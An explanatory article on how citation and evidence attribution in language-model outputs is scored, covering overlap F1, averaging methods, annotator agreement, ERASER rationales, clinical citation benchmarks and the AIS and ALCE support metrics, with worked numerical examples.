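# Measuring whether language-model explanations cite the evidence they rely on

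## What is being scored, and what precision, recall and F1 mean

Many systems built on language models attach citations to what they write, linking a sentence or phrase to a piece of source text so that readers can check it. A citation can go wrong by pointing to a passage that doesn't support the sentence, one that nobody else would have picked, or one that had no effect on what the model wrote. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence and examines 300 metrics for evaluating it. In-line citations, which directly follow the words they support, appeared in 62% of the studies.

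The source text often reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Schreieder and colleagues point out that a standard retrieval-augmented system needs an extra mechanism for referring back to those documents. In other systems, the user supplies the evidence directly. In either case, the model also has parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training, so it can write a correct sentence without using anything in the prompt. This causes much of the difficulty in scoring citations.

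*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) includes an example about a claim that in 2018 Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The claim comes with a numbered list of evidence passages and the verdict "false". Passage 9 states that Facebook makes no donations based on shares or comments, passage 10 identifies the post as a long-running scam, and passage 11 mentions a 2015 statement about such scams from the Better Business Bureau. A language model used the claim, evidence and verdict to write a one-paragraph explanation. The explanation cites passage 9 after the sentence about donations, passage 10 after the sentence about the scam, and passage 11 after a sentence about how such posts help their makers deceive more people.

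Two details of the set-up, neither visible in the finished explanation, limit what those markers can mean. The model received the verdict along with the claim, so its explanation can't be a record of how anyone reached that verdict. The model was also instructed to use every passage it received, and those passages were chosen in a separate, earlier step.

### Support, human selection and reliance

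For any one of those markers, a researcher can ask whether the passage, read alone or with others, establishes the sentence's claim (support), whether a person choosing evidence for that claim would have chosen the passage (human selection), and whether the model's output depended on the passage (reliance).

The answers can easily differ. Suppose the claim to check is "Bonn is the capital of Germany", and the model has these passages:

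1. The capital of Germany is Berlin.
2. Berlin has been the capital of reunified Germany since 1990.
3. Berlin has excellent night-life.

A fact-checker marks passage 1 and stops, because one passage is enough. The model writes "The capital is Berlin" and cites passage 2, which supports the sentence. The citation fails on human selection because the fact-checker marked a different passage. It also fails on reliance if the model knew the answer from training and would have written the same words with all three passages deleted. In that case, citing passage 1 instead would pass on human selection but still fail on reliance.

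The reverse is also possible. Suppose a passage says that an obscure local bridge opened in spring 1911, and the model writes that it opened in April 1911. The fact-checker marked the passage, and it was the model's only source for the year, so human selection and reliance both hold. Support doesn't hold, because the passage doesn't give the month.

The Berlin case extends an example from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model attaches it to an answer it already had, and they stress that the output looks the same whether the model read the fact or remembered it. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement. By that definition the bridge citation is unfaithful, even though it correctly reports where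 the year came from. An evaluator has to score support and reliance separately to know which one failed.

Papers use "faithfulness" for both support and reliance, so faithfulness scores from two papers may measure different things. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), it means support, defined as a classifier giving at least a 0.5 probability that the cited source entails the claim. A system can score well on this measure while citing sources outside the set that the benchmark counts as correct. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) likewise describes a "faithfulness gap" where citations fail to support claims. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses the word only for reliance, meaning that the model's internal computation used the cited document.

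*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) separately scores whether an answer is right, whether its citations match the documents that a benchmark lists as supporting, and whether deleting a document changes the output. In one question, about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality, the citations matched the benchmark even though one cited document had only weak influence on the output and seven uncited ones shifted it. This example shows that the scores can disagree on a real output. It doesn't show how often they do, because it is a single question and the paper's cut-off for "influential" normally flags about half the documents by design.

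### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The distinction predates citation scoring. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning, and acts on it.

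They argue that human judgment can't measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation matched its reasoning wouldn't need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write an answer key. Annotators can record what a model should have used, but a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones, and scoring the model against what it should have done moves the measurement back towards plausibility.

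Checking whether explanations make users more successful also doesn't show whether those explanations reflect what drove the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would misrepresent what drove the model every time.

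By this argument, people can judge support in citations well, and their choices define human selection, but they can't judge reliance by reading. They can still test it with experiments, such as altering or deleting a passage and watching what the model does. Even then, the result will probably be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation method would pass a strict yes-or-no test and asked for graded measures. The problem is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can only assess faithfulness through proxies, and that the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

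### Precision, recall and F1 on sets

Most scores in this field compare the set S of passages that the model selected with the set G of passages that people marked. The overlap, S ∩ G, contains the passages in both sets, and |S| is the number of passages in S.

- Precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|, the share of the model's selection that people also marked.
- Recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|, the share of people's selection that the model found.
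- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|).

In the Facebook example, people marked passages 9, 10 and 11. Suppose a model picks 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Two of its five picks are in the human set, so precision is 2/5, or 0.40. The model picked two of the three passages that people marked, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 is 4/8, or 0.50.

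F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by selecting every passage. If the claim came with twelve passages and the model selected them all, recall would be 1.00 and precision would be 3/12, or 0.25. F1 would then be 0.40, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary average.

The formulas work for any kind of item. Faizan and Alharthi use document titles. Over 7,405 questions, they report a mean F1 of 0.72, but only 54% of the answers were correct, so a good evidence score doesn't guarantee a right answer. Xing and colleagues also use sentences. They hide the markers for one passage and ask people which sentences should carry them. Papers that test whether citations support the text define the terms differently. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall is, of the sentences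 that need a source, the share that their citations fully support. To interpret a precision of 0.7, a reader needs to know what the items were and who or what supplied the reference.

### Averaging over many claims

A benchmark has many claims, and there are at least three ways to combine their scores into one F1. Here are two invented claims, one where the model selected too little evidence and one where it selected far too much.

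| | Selected | Marked by people | Overlap | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claim B | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the F1 scores | | | | | | 0.53 |
| F1 of the mean precision and mean recall | | | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pooled counts | 13 | 5 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The same output scores 0.53, 0.68 or 0.44, depending on the method. The second method gives the highest score because it lets claim A's high precision offset claim B's low precision, and claim B's high recall offset claim A's low recall, although no single claim had both. Pooling adds up the counts before dividing, so a claim with a large selection weighs more, and here claim B lowers the score.

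Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed how far the first two methods can diverge. They were averaging over classes in a classification task, but the same algebra applies to claims. The F1 of the mean precision and mean recall is never below the mean of the individual F1 scores. The two are equal when the ratio of precision to recall is the same for every item. The gap approaches 0.5 when half the items have high precision and almost no recall, and the other half have high recall and almost no precision. The two methods can also rank classifiers differently. In one of the paper's examples, a change in a classifier's errors raises one figure from 0.50 to 0.55 and lowers the other from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of the individual F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

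Xing and colleagues report that when GPT-4 chose the evidence, its mean precision against the human selection was 0.40, its mean recall 0.75 and its F1 0.47. Applying the F1 formula to the mean precision and recall gives 0.52. The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because the mean of the per-claim F1 scores is normally lower than the F1 calculated from those means.

Pooled scores are often called "micro" and averaged scores "macro". Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal accuracy in ordinary classification, where each item gets exactly one label and so every wrong label is also a missed correct one. This doesn't hold for sets of evidence, because a model may select thirteen passages where people marked five. Pooled precision and recall then differ, as they do in the table.

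### Gold labels, automatic judges and agreement

Gold labels are the human annotations that a scoring scheme treats as correct. In the Facebook example, they are the numbers 9, 10 and 11. Gold labels count as correct by convention, and *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) warns that they may list only some of the passages that would suffice.

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software to judge instead. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that decides whether a first text entails a second. Xing and colleagues gave theirs an evidence passage and only one sentence of the explanation at a time. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to make the decision a human annotator would make. Their LLM judge received the passage and the whole explanation, with instructions much like those for people.

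Whoever does the judging, it matters whether independent judges agree, and the raw percentage of agreement is a poor measure of this because judges can often agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* describes a task where 95% of items belong to one category. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Citation data is similarly lopsided when most sentences in an explanation should not cite a given passage.

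Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance: kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator used each label. In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items and would be expected to agree on 54 by chance, so kappa is 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35.

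Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two people agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095. Alpha can be computed for any number of annotators, even when some answers are missing, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two answers.

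Xing and colleagues chose alpha over kappa because of that last freedom. Each of their annotators returned a set of sentences, possibly an empty one, and kappa in its usual form requires a single label per item. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of sentences picked by either annotator that both picked. If one annotator picks sentences 3 and 4 and another picks only sentence 4, the distance is 0.5, so the pair counts as half a disagreement. An exact-match rule would count it as a full disagreement.

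High agreement shows that annotators understood the instructions in the same way, but not that they were right. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

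## Scoring selected evidence by its overlap with what people marked

The oldest way to score evidence predates citations written by language models. People read a document, answer a question about it, and highlight the text that justifies the answer. A system does the same task, and researchers measure how closely its highlights match the human ones. This tests whether the system's highlights support its answer only indirectly, through the judgment of the people who marked the document, and it doesn't test whether the system relied on the text it highlighted.

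Researchers had been collecting such highlights, called rationales, for more than a decade before *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets into one format with a common set of metrics. Until then, research groups had used different data and scores, which made their methods hard to compare.

| Dataset | What the system decides | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or didn't significantly change an outcome | 4,761 |
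| BoolQ | the answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 |
| CoS-E | the answer to a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 16 |

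A token here is a word or a punctuation mark. DeYoung and colleagues tested small classifiers, many of them based on BERT, an early language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. These classifiers produced a label and a selection or ranking of tokens from the input, with no written explanation. They are long out of date, but *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents the metrics as measures of plausibility.

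### Three overlap scores

Suppose a person marks tokens 10 to 19 of a document and the model marks tokens 15 to 26. The person marked 10 tokens, the model marked 12, and they have 5 in common.

Token-level F1 treats each token as an item. Precision is 5/12, or 0.42, recall is 5/10, or 0.50, and F1 is 10/22, or 0.45.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that both marked divided by the number that either marked, which here is 5/17, or 0.29. DeYoung and colleagues borrowed it from computer vision. They count a highlighted span as a match if its IoU with any human span is above 0.5, and calculate an F1 from the matches. In this example each side has one span and the two don't match, so the IoU F1 is zero. They used a threshold to be more lenient than an exact-match rule, which would count a good highlight as a miss if it had one extra token, even though the extra token usually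 wouldn't change its meaning.

For a single pair of spans, token F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67. If the model had marked tokens 14 to 23, token F1 would be 0.60 and there would still be no match. Moving the highlight one token left, to tokens 13 to 22, raises token F1 to 0.70 and the IoU score from zero to one.

The choice of unit can matter even more than the formula. If tokens 8 to 28 form a single sentence and the evaluator replaces each highlight with the sentence containing it, the two highlights become identical and F1 is 1, compared with the earlier scores of 0 and 0.45. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, chose sentences as their unit so that length wouldn't affect the result. Longer sentences count for more when the unit is the token. If people mark a sentence of 40 tokens and another of 5, a model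 that finds only the long one has a token recall of 0.89 and a sentence recall of 0.50.

These differences can change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the ERASER systems, a first component selects text from a movie review, and a second component sees only that text and decides whether the review is positive. DeYoung and colleagues trained the system with and without human highlights. Training on the highlights raised its IoU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285, so whether the highlights helped depends on which score is used. When trained without them, the system was probably picking scattered words, some of which fell inside human highlights but didn't cover enough of any one highlight to match it.

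That system is also a rare case where there is little doubt about what the prediction relied on, because the second component received only the selected text from the review. The version without human highlights classified reviews well, with an F1 of 0.920 on the labels, but its IoU F1 was close to zero. Low overlap with what people marked therefore doesn't show that a system has misreported what it used.

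The third score is for methods that rank tokens by importance instead of selecting some of them. Any cut-off in the ranking produces a selection with its own precision and recall, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises all the cut-offs. Suppose a person marked two tokens out of five, and the method ranks those two first and third. The top token alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while the top three together have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each marked token, which here gives (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83.

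A random ranking scores above zero on this measure, and its score varies widely between datasets. On Evidence Inference, where people marked little more than 1% of the text, a random ranking scored 0.014, while ranking tokens by the model's attention weights, which control how much each token feeds into the processing of others, scored 0.506. On CoS-E, a random ranking scored 0.594, attention scored 0.606, and two other methods scored 0.585 and 0.544. The 0.585 is slightly worse than chance, even though it is higher than attention's score on Evidence Inference.

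### How closely people agree with each other

People don't all highlight the same text, so DeYoung and colleagues measured the overlap between human annotators on six of the seven datasets. For comparison, the last column shows results for one of their systems, a pair of BERT models trained on human highlights.

| Dataset | F1 between people | Precision | Recall | Documents checked | Token F1 of the BERT system |
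|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 199 | 0.134 |
| CoS-E | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 100 | 0.519 |
| MultiRC | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 99 | 0.412 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 96 | 0.145 |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 9,807 | 0.701 |
| FEVER | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 24 | 0.812 |

A system's score is hard to interpret without the human score on the same dataset. A system with an F1 of 0.60 would match the reference about as well as a typical annotator does on BoolQ, but much less well than one does on FEVER. The BERT system came close to the human level on FEVER but fell far short of it on BoolQ.

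A system can score higher than the human figure. On BoolQ, the reference was a majority vote of three annotators on each token, so a system that reproduced the vote perfectly would score 1, although the annotators averaged 0.62. But gains above the human level are hard to interpret, because the system may be finding better evidence or may have learned where this particular group of annotators tends to start and stop highlighting.

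On BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included the annotator's own vote, which raises the human agreement figures. Movie Reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably meant both. Each annotator's highlights necessarily include anything both marked, which would explain the recall of 0.989. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked a sample themselves and compared it with the existing highlights, and the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The BoolQ annotators were crowd workers who spent an average of 21 minutes on each article. So the gap between 0.62 and 0.87 partly reflects who did the marking and how much they had to read.

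Comparisons across papers are even riskier. Glockner and colleagues report an F1 of 0.919 on FEVER for a model trained on human highlights, compared with 0.871 for humans. These figures don't show that the model outperformed people, because they measure overlap by sentence and the model was scored against whichever human rationale was closest to its choice.

### Enough evidence, or all of it

An annotator can stop once the highlights justify the answer, or carry on until they cover everything that bears on it. DeYoung and colleagues call the first kind of rationale sufficient and the second comprehensive. (Confusingly, they also use "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" for two scores that test reliance by deleting text.)

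The two instructions produce very different labels. In the original Movie Reviews data, people marked 7.45% of the text in the validation set. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in a sample of 50 reviews, the share rose to 19.10%. The new annotators marked about 12 passages per review instead of 8, and the passages were nearly twice as long. In Evidence Inference, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%, and the number of passages per question from about 1.3 to 5. These comparisons are rough because the exhaustive samples are smaller than the original sets, but sampling is unlikely to explain a threefold increase.

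Suppose a system selects exactly the 19.10% of a review that exhaustive annotators would mark, and an evaluator scores it against the 7.45% originally highlighted. Even if the selection includes all the original highlights, precision is only 0.39 and F1 is 0.56. The system has made no mistakes, and most of the text counted against it is evidence that the first annotators had no reason to mark.

Recall has a different problem, because its meaning depends on whether annotators marked all the evidence. If they did, a recall of 0.5 means that the system missed half of it. If they stopped when they had enough, recall measures only how much of one person's selection the system found, and a system that found an equally good passage elsewhere in the document could have a recall of zero. DeYoung and colleagues accept that recall measures completeness "only noisily" on such data.

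A document may contain several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient, so Glockner and colleagues check only whether the system found enough. In one of their examples, the claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages, and two sentences in the document each establish it. One says that Crawford married four times, and the next describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. If the labels pooled both sentences, a model that chose one would have a recall of 0.5. It gets full marks when its choice is scored against the closest single rationale. This method works only if someone has recorded the alternatives separately, and it gives no credit for valid evidence that nobody marked.

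Their approach can also check the answer and the evidence together. They count a prediction as right for the right reasons if the label is correct and the model selected every sentence of at least one human rationale. On FEVER, their best models met both conditions for 83.9% of claims. On MultiRC, where every rationale has at least two sentences, a model that could select two sentences met them for only 7.1% of questions, although its evidence F1 was 0.51. An F1 around 0.5 can come from a system that nearly always finds only part of the evidence needed.

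### Ranking evidence in 2026

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same comparison to current models. It uses System One models, which are classifiers built from language models that return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The method ranks the parts of a document by how likely they are to be evidence for the question. Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence relevant to the question, and that this differs from finding what influenced the model.

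To train the method, the researchers delete one unit of a document at a time (usually a sentence, table row or heading) and record how far the probability of the model's answer falls. They then fit a weighted sum of the model's attention weights to predict those falls. The trained method can rank all the units in the same pass that produces the answer, adding 2–7% to the median running time. Human highlights are used only for scoring.

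The test covers 3,279 questions from seven datasets, two of which, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, were also in ERASER. A typical document has 36 units, and people marked an average of 2.4 units per question. Human highlights don't always follow the boundaries between units, so Cheng and colleagues count a unit as marked if its overlap with a highlight contains at least half the characters of the shorter of the two. This is looser than ERASER's rule. For example, a span of tokens 10 to 19 and a span of tokens 15 to 26 have an IoU of 0.29, which fails ERASER's rule. They share 5 tokens, half of the shorter span, so they would just pass the looser rule if all tokens were the same length.

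A loose rule could credit a long unit for containing a short highlight. This seems to be a small problem here because only 2.9% of the marked units are mostly text that nobody highlighted, though the figure is 10.8% for the contracts in one dataset.

There are three scores:

- Hit@1 is the share of questions where people had marked the top-ranked unit.
- Recall@5 is the share of the marked units that appear in the top five.
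- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked unit ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random ranking scores about 50%.

These are the results, in percent, for Jeff-1.1-Large, one of the eight main models in the test.

| Ranking method | Hit@1 | Recall@5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| ContextCite-128 (128 runs with random deletions) | 86.4 | 77.5 | 84.5 |
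| Leave-one-out (deleting each unit in turn) | 78.4 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| BM25 (matching words with the question) | 39.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 |
| Random | 9.9 | 22.4 | 50.8 |

Jevidence had the highest Hit@1 on six of the eight models, and ContextCite-128 beat it on the other two. Jevidence's scores ranged from 73.8% to 90.3% across all eight. These scores can change a lot with a small change to the method. On one model, Hit@1 for the financial questions was 69.3%, but it would have been 93.5% if the method had averaged attention over seven positions in the prompt instead of eight.

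A Hit@1 of 90% is also a weaker result than an F1 of 0.90, because Hit@1 only requires the top-ranked unit to be one that people marked. On questions about government guidance, where people marked 3.7 units on average, Jeff-1.1-Large had a Hit@1 of 92%, but its top five contained only about 70% of the marked units. Word matching scored slightly higher than leave-one-out on AUROC but had half its Hit@1. Cheng and colleagues excluded questions without marked evidence, so no method could lose points for selecting evidence where there was none.

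Jevidence agrees with people better than leave-one-out does, although it learned from leave-one-out scores. Cheng and colleagues found that the two methods were close on questions where deleting one marked unit lowered the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, with a gap of 1.2 points on Jeff-1.1-Large. On the remaining questions, Jevidence led by 20 to 30 points. The model could answer some of these without the document. Jevidence still tended to put a human-marked sentence first, which helps a reader check the answer. But the answer didn't depend on that sentence, so a method that tracked reliance perfectly could score worse on these questions.

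### Citations scored against clinicians' labels

Other recent benchmarks use plain F1. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applies it to rationales for diagnosis codes in medical records and finds that rationales written by large language models agree best with human annotations.

ArchEHR-QA applies the method to citations in generated text. Its systems answer patients' questions about a hospital stay and cite numbered sentences from the clinical notes. Annotators labelled each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025, *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*). The strict score counts only essential sentences as correct, and the lenient score also counts supplementary ones.

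*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives an example in which a patient asks whether medication could have cleared a blocked bile duct without a procedure. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 of the notes are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant. A sample answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of its four citations are essential, and they cover two of the four essential sentences, so strict precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The lenient score also accepts supplementary sentences, so three of the four citations are correct and they cover three of the six acceptable sentences, for an F1 of 0.60.

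Despite its name, the benchmark's "Factuality" score doesn't check whether the answer is true or whether the citations support it. The sample answer cites sentence 3 after stating that an antibiotic was used against infection and couldn't clear the blockage. Sentence 3 recommends the antibiotic, so it is relevant to only the first half of that statement. The citation still gets no credit, because the annotators decided that the answer didn't need sentence 3.

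Reviewers changed many of those decisions. When clinicians first reviewed the labels, they kept 77.1% of them, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. The most common change both times was from essential to supplementary. The organisers of the 2025 competition revised the labels and then rescored the entries. ArgHiTZ's strict F1 fell from 60.5% to 50.1%, moving the team from first place to twelfth, while LAMAR rose from sixth to first. Differences of a few points between systems on this benchmark could easily come from the labels.

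Entrants in the 2026 competition had to select the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026). Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, came third with a strict F1 of 62.9%. They had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 draft answers and then decide which sentences those answers needed. Their lenient F1 was 70.4%, but their recall was the same on both scores. This suggests that the 2026 scoring no longer penalised systems for leaving out supplementary sentences. If so, lenient scores from the two years aren't comparable.

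Arvan and colleagues also scored 79.8% on a task where the system is given a clinician's answer and has to match each of its sentences to the notes. The test cases and method were different too, but part of the 17-point gap probably comes from having the answer fixed in advance. Two people who would answer the patient differently need different evidence, and an overlap score counts that difference as an error even if each cites the right evidence for their own answer.

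## Scoring whether the cited passages support each sentence

In support scoring, a person or a model reads each sentence alongside the passages it cites and judges whether they establish what it says. Unlike overlap scoring, this doesn't need a list of correct passages prepared in advance, so it can be used, for example, on answers that draw on a live web search.

### The "According to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the definition of support that later scoring schemes adopted, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s passes if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the set of cited passages.

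Suppose a paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and says that the album *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968, but doesn't mention his age. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" still passes, because the reader can calculate his age from the two dates. A sentence can also pass and be false. If the paragraph gave the wrong birth year, a sentence with the age calculated from that year would pass, and one with his real age would fail.

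Many sentences can't be tested as written because their meaning depends on context. A user might ask about George Harrison's first solo album, then ask how old he was when it came out, and the system might answer "25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to the answer's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps its meaning in context but can be understood on its own. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his first solo album came out". Shortening it to "George Harrison was 25 years old" would leave out when he was that age.

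The full definition has four conditions. The system must supply the passages along with the sentence, a reader must be able to tell what the sentence means in context (its explicature), that meaning must be a statement rather than, for instance, a question, and the reader must affirm that it is true according to the passages. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", nobody could tell which band it meant, so the answer would fail the second condition regardless of what the passages contained.

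Annotators first judged, without seeing the source, whether the output was clear, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps and forgive vague wording. They then marked the output as attributable only if the source supported all of it. An output failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

Some sentences are still hard to score. In one invented example, the source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the sentence gives the length of the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues expected people to disagree on cases like this, and had five annotators judge every output.

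### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used this test to score whole responses. Annotators judged whether each citation supported its sentence fully, partially or not at all, and whether all of a sentence's citations together supported it fully.

- Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a source.
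- Citation precision = (F + P) / N, where N is the number of citations in the response, F is the number that fully support their sentence, and P is the number of partially supporting citations that qualify for credit.
- Citation F1 = the harmonic mean of the two.

A partially supporting citation counts toward precision only if the sentence's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. In the paper's example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One cited page mentions only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol. Both citations count, because a system shouldn't lose points for combining sources. If the sentence cited only the first page, that citation would not count. If it cited both pages and a third that states both benefits, only the third would count, and precision would be 1/3.

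Overlap precision and recall both count the same kind of item, but the scores of the same name used here do not. Precision is a share of citations, recall is a share of sentences, and F1 averages the two. Suppose a response has two sentences with one citation each, and only the first citation supports its sentence. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. If the model adds two more citations to the first sentence, each fully supporting it, precision rises to 0.75, recall stays at 0.50 and F1 rises to 0.60, although the reader has gained little and the second sentence is still unsupported.

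Citation recall also doesn't measure how much of the available evidence the model found. A response with only one sentence has a recall of 1.00 if its citations support that sentence, no matter how much other evidence the model ignored. So a citation F1 of 0.60 isn't comparable to an overlap F1 of 0.60, even though both are calculated with the same formula.

### Automating the scores

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses an NLI model instead of people to make these judgments. φ(premise, hypothesis) is 1 if the model classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. C is the set of passages that sentence s cites.

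- The recall of s is 1 if C isn't empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is "irrelevant" if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C joined together, s) = 1.
- The precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. The NLI model outputs only yes or no, so it can't detect partial support. The rule for irrelevance instead checks whether the other citations support the sentence without the one being tested.

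The substitute can give a very different result. Suppose a sentence says that a bridge opened in 1911 and closed in 1974, and cites passages a, b and c. Passages a and c give only the opening year, and b gives only the closing year. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, precision is 3/3 because no passage supports the whole sentence alone, all three together do, and each supports part of it.

ALCE tests the citations one at a time. Passages b and c support the whole sentence without a, and passages a and b support it without c, so ALCE labels both a and c irrelevant, even though the reader needs one of them. Passage b counts because neither a nor c gives the closing year. Precision is therefore 1/3. Recall is 1 in both schemes, so the F1 for this sentence is 0.50 under ALCE and 1.00 under the other scheme.

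Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule wrongly penalises such citations. They tried prompting ChatGPT to recognise partial support, but it performed poorly. They did not intend to require the smallest possible set of citations, since human writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers of medical advice may want them. The formula allows extra sources when each supports the whole sentence, but penalises a source that supports only a part already covered by the other citations.

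The human evaluation used a third rule, which counted a citation if the sentence had full support and the citation gave at least partial support. The bridge sentence would get 3/3 under this rule. But the rule would also give full credit to a page that supports half a sentence when another cited page supports all of it, which neither of the other two rules does.

### Sentences or smaller claims

Both schemes score whole sentences, so the result can depend on how a model divides facts into sentences. If one sentence contains four facts and its citations support three, its recall is 0, but if the model writes the same facts as four sentences with the same sources, recall is 0.75. Liu and colleagues knew that sentences often contain several claims, but they found no clear linguistic definition of a claim and scored sentences because others could reproduce the results.

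*ALiiCE* (2024) scores parts of a sentence separately when a model puts citations in the middle of it. For example, a model might write "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" and cite page 1 after "glass" and page 2 after "plastic". The method parses the sentence into a grammatical tree, finds the word next to each citation, and prunes the parts of the tree that belong to the other citation. This leaves "Cups can be made of glass" for page 1 and "Cups can be made of plastic" for page 2. The method then applies ALCE's formulas to each claim.

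Suppose page 1 mentions both materials and page 2 mentions only plastic. Under ALCE, page 2 counts as irrelevant because page 1 supports the whole sentence, so precision is 1/2. Liu and colleagues' rule also gives 1/2. But a careful writer would put the page 2 citation in the same place, and it gets full credit when the claims are scored separately.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also expose citation errors. If a sentence cites page 1 for a claim about glass and page 2 for a claim about plastic, but page 1 mentions only plastic and page 2 only glass, the citations are swapped. ALCE still gives the sentence a recall of 1 because the two pages together support it, whereas checking each claim against its own citation finds both unsupported.

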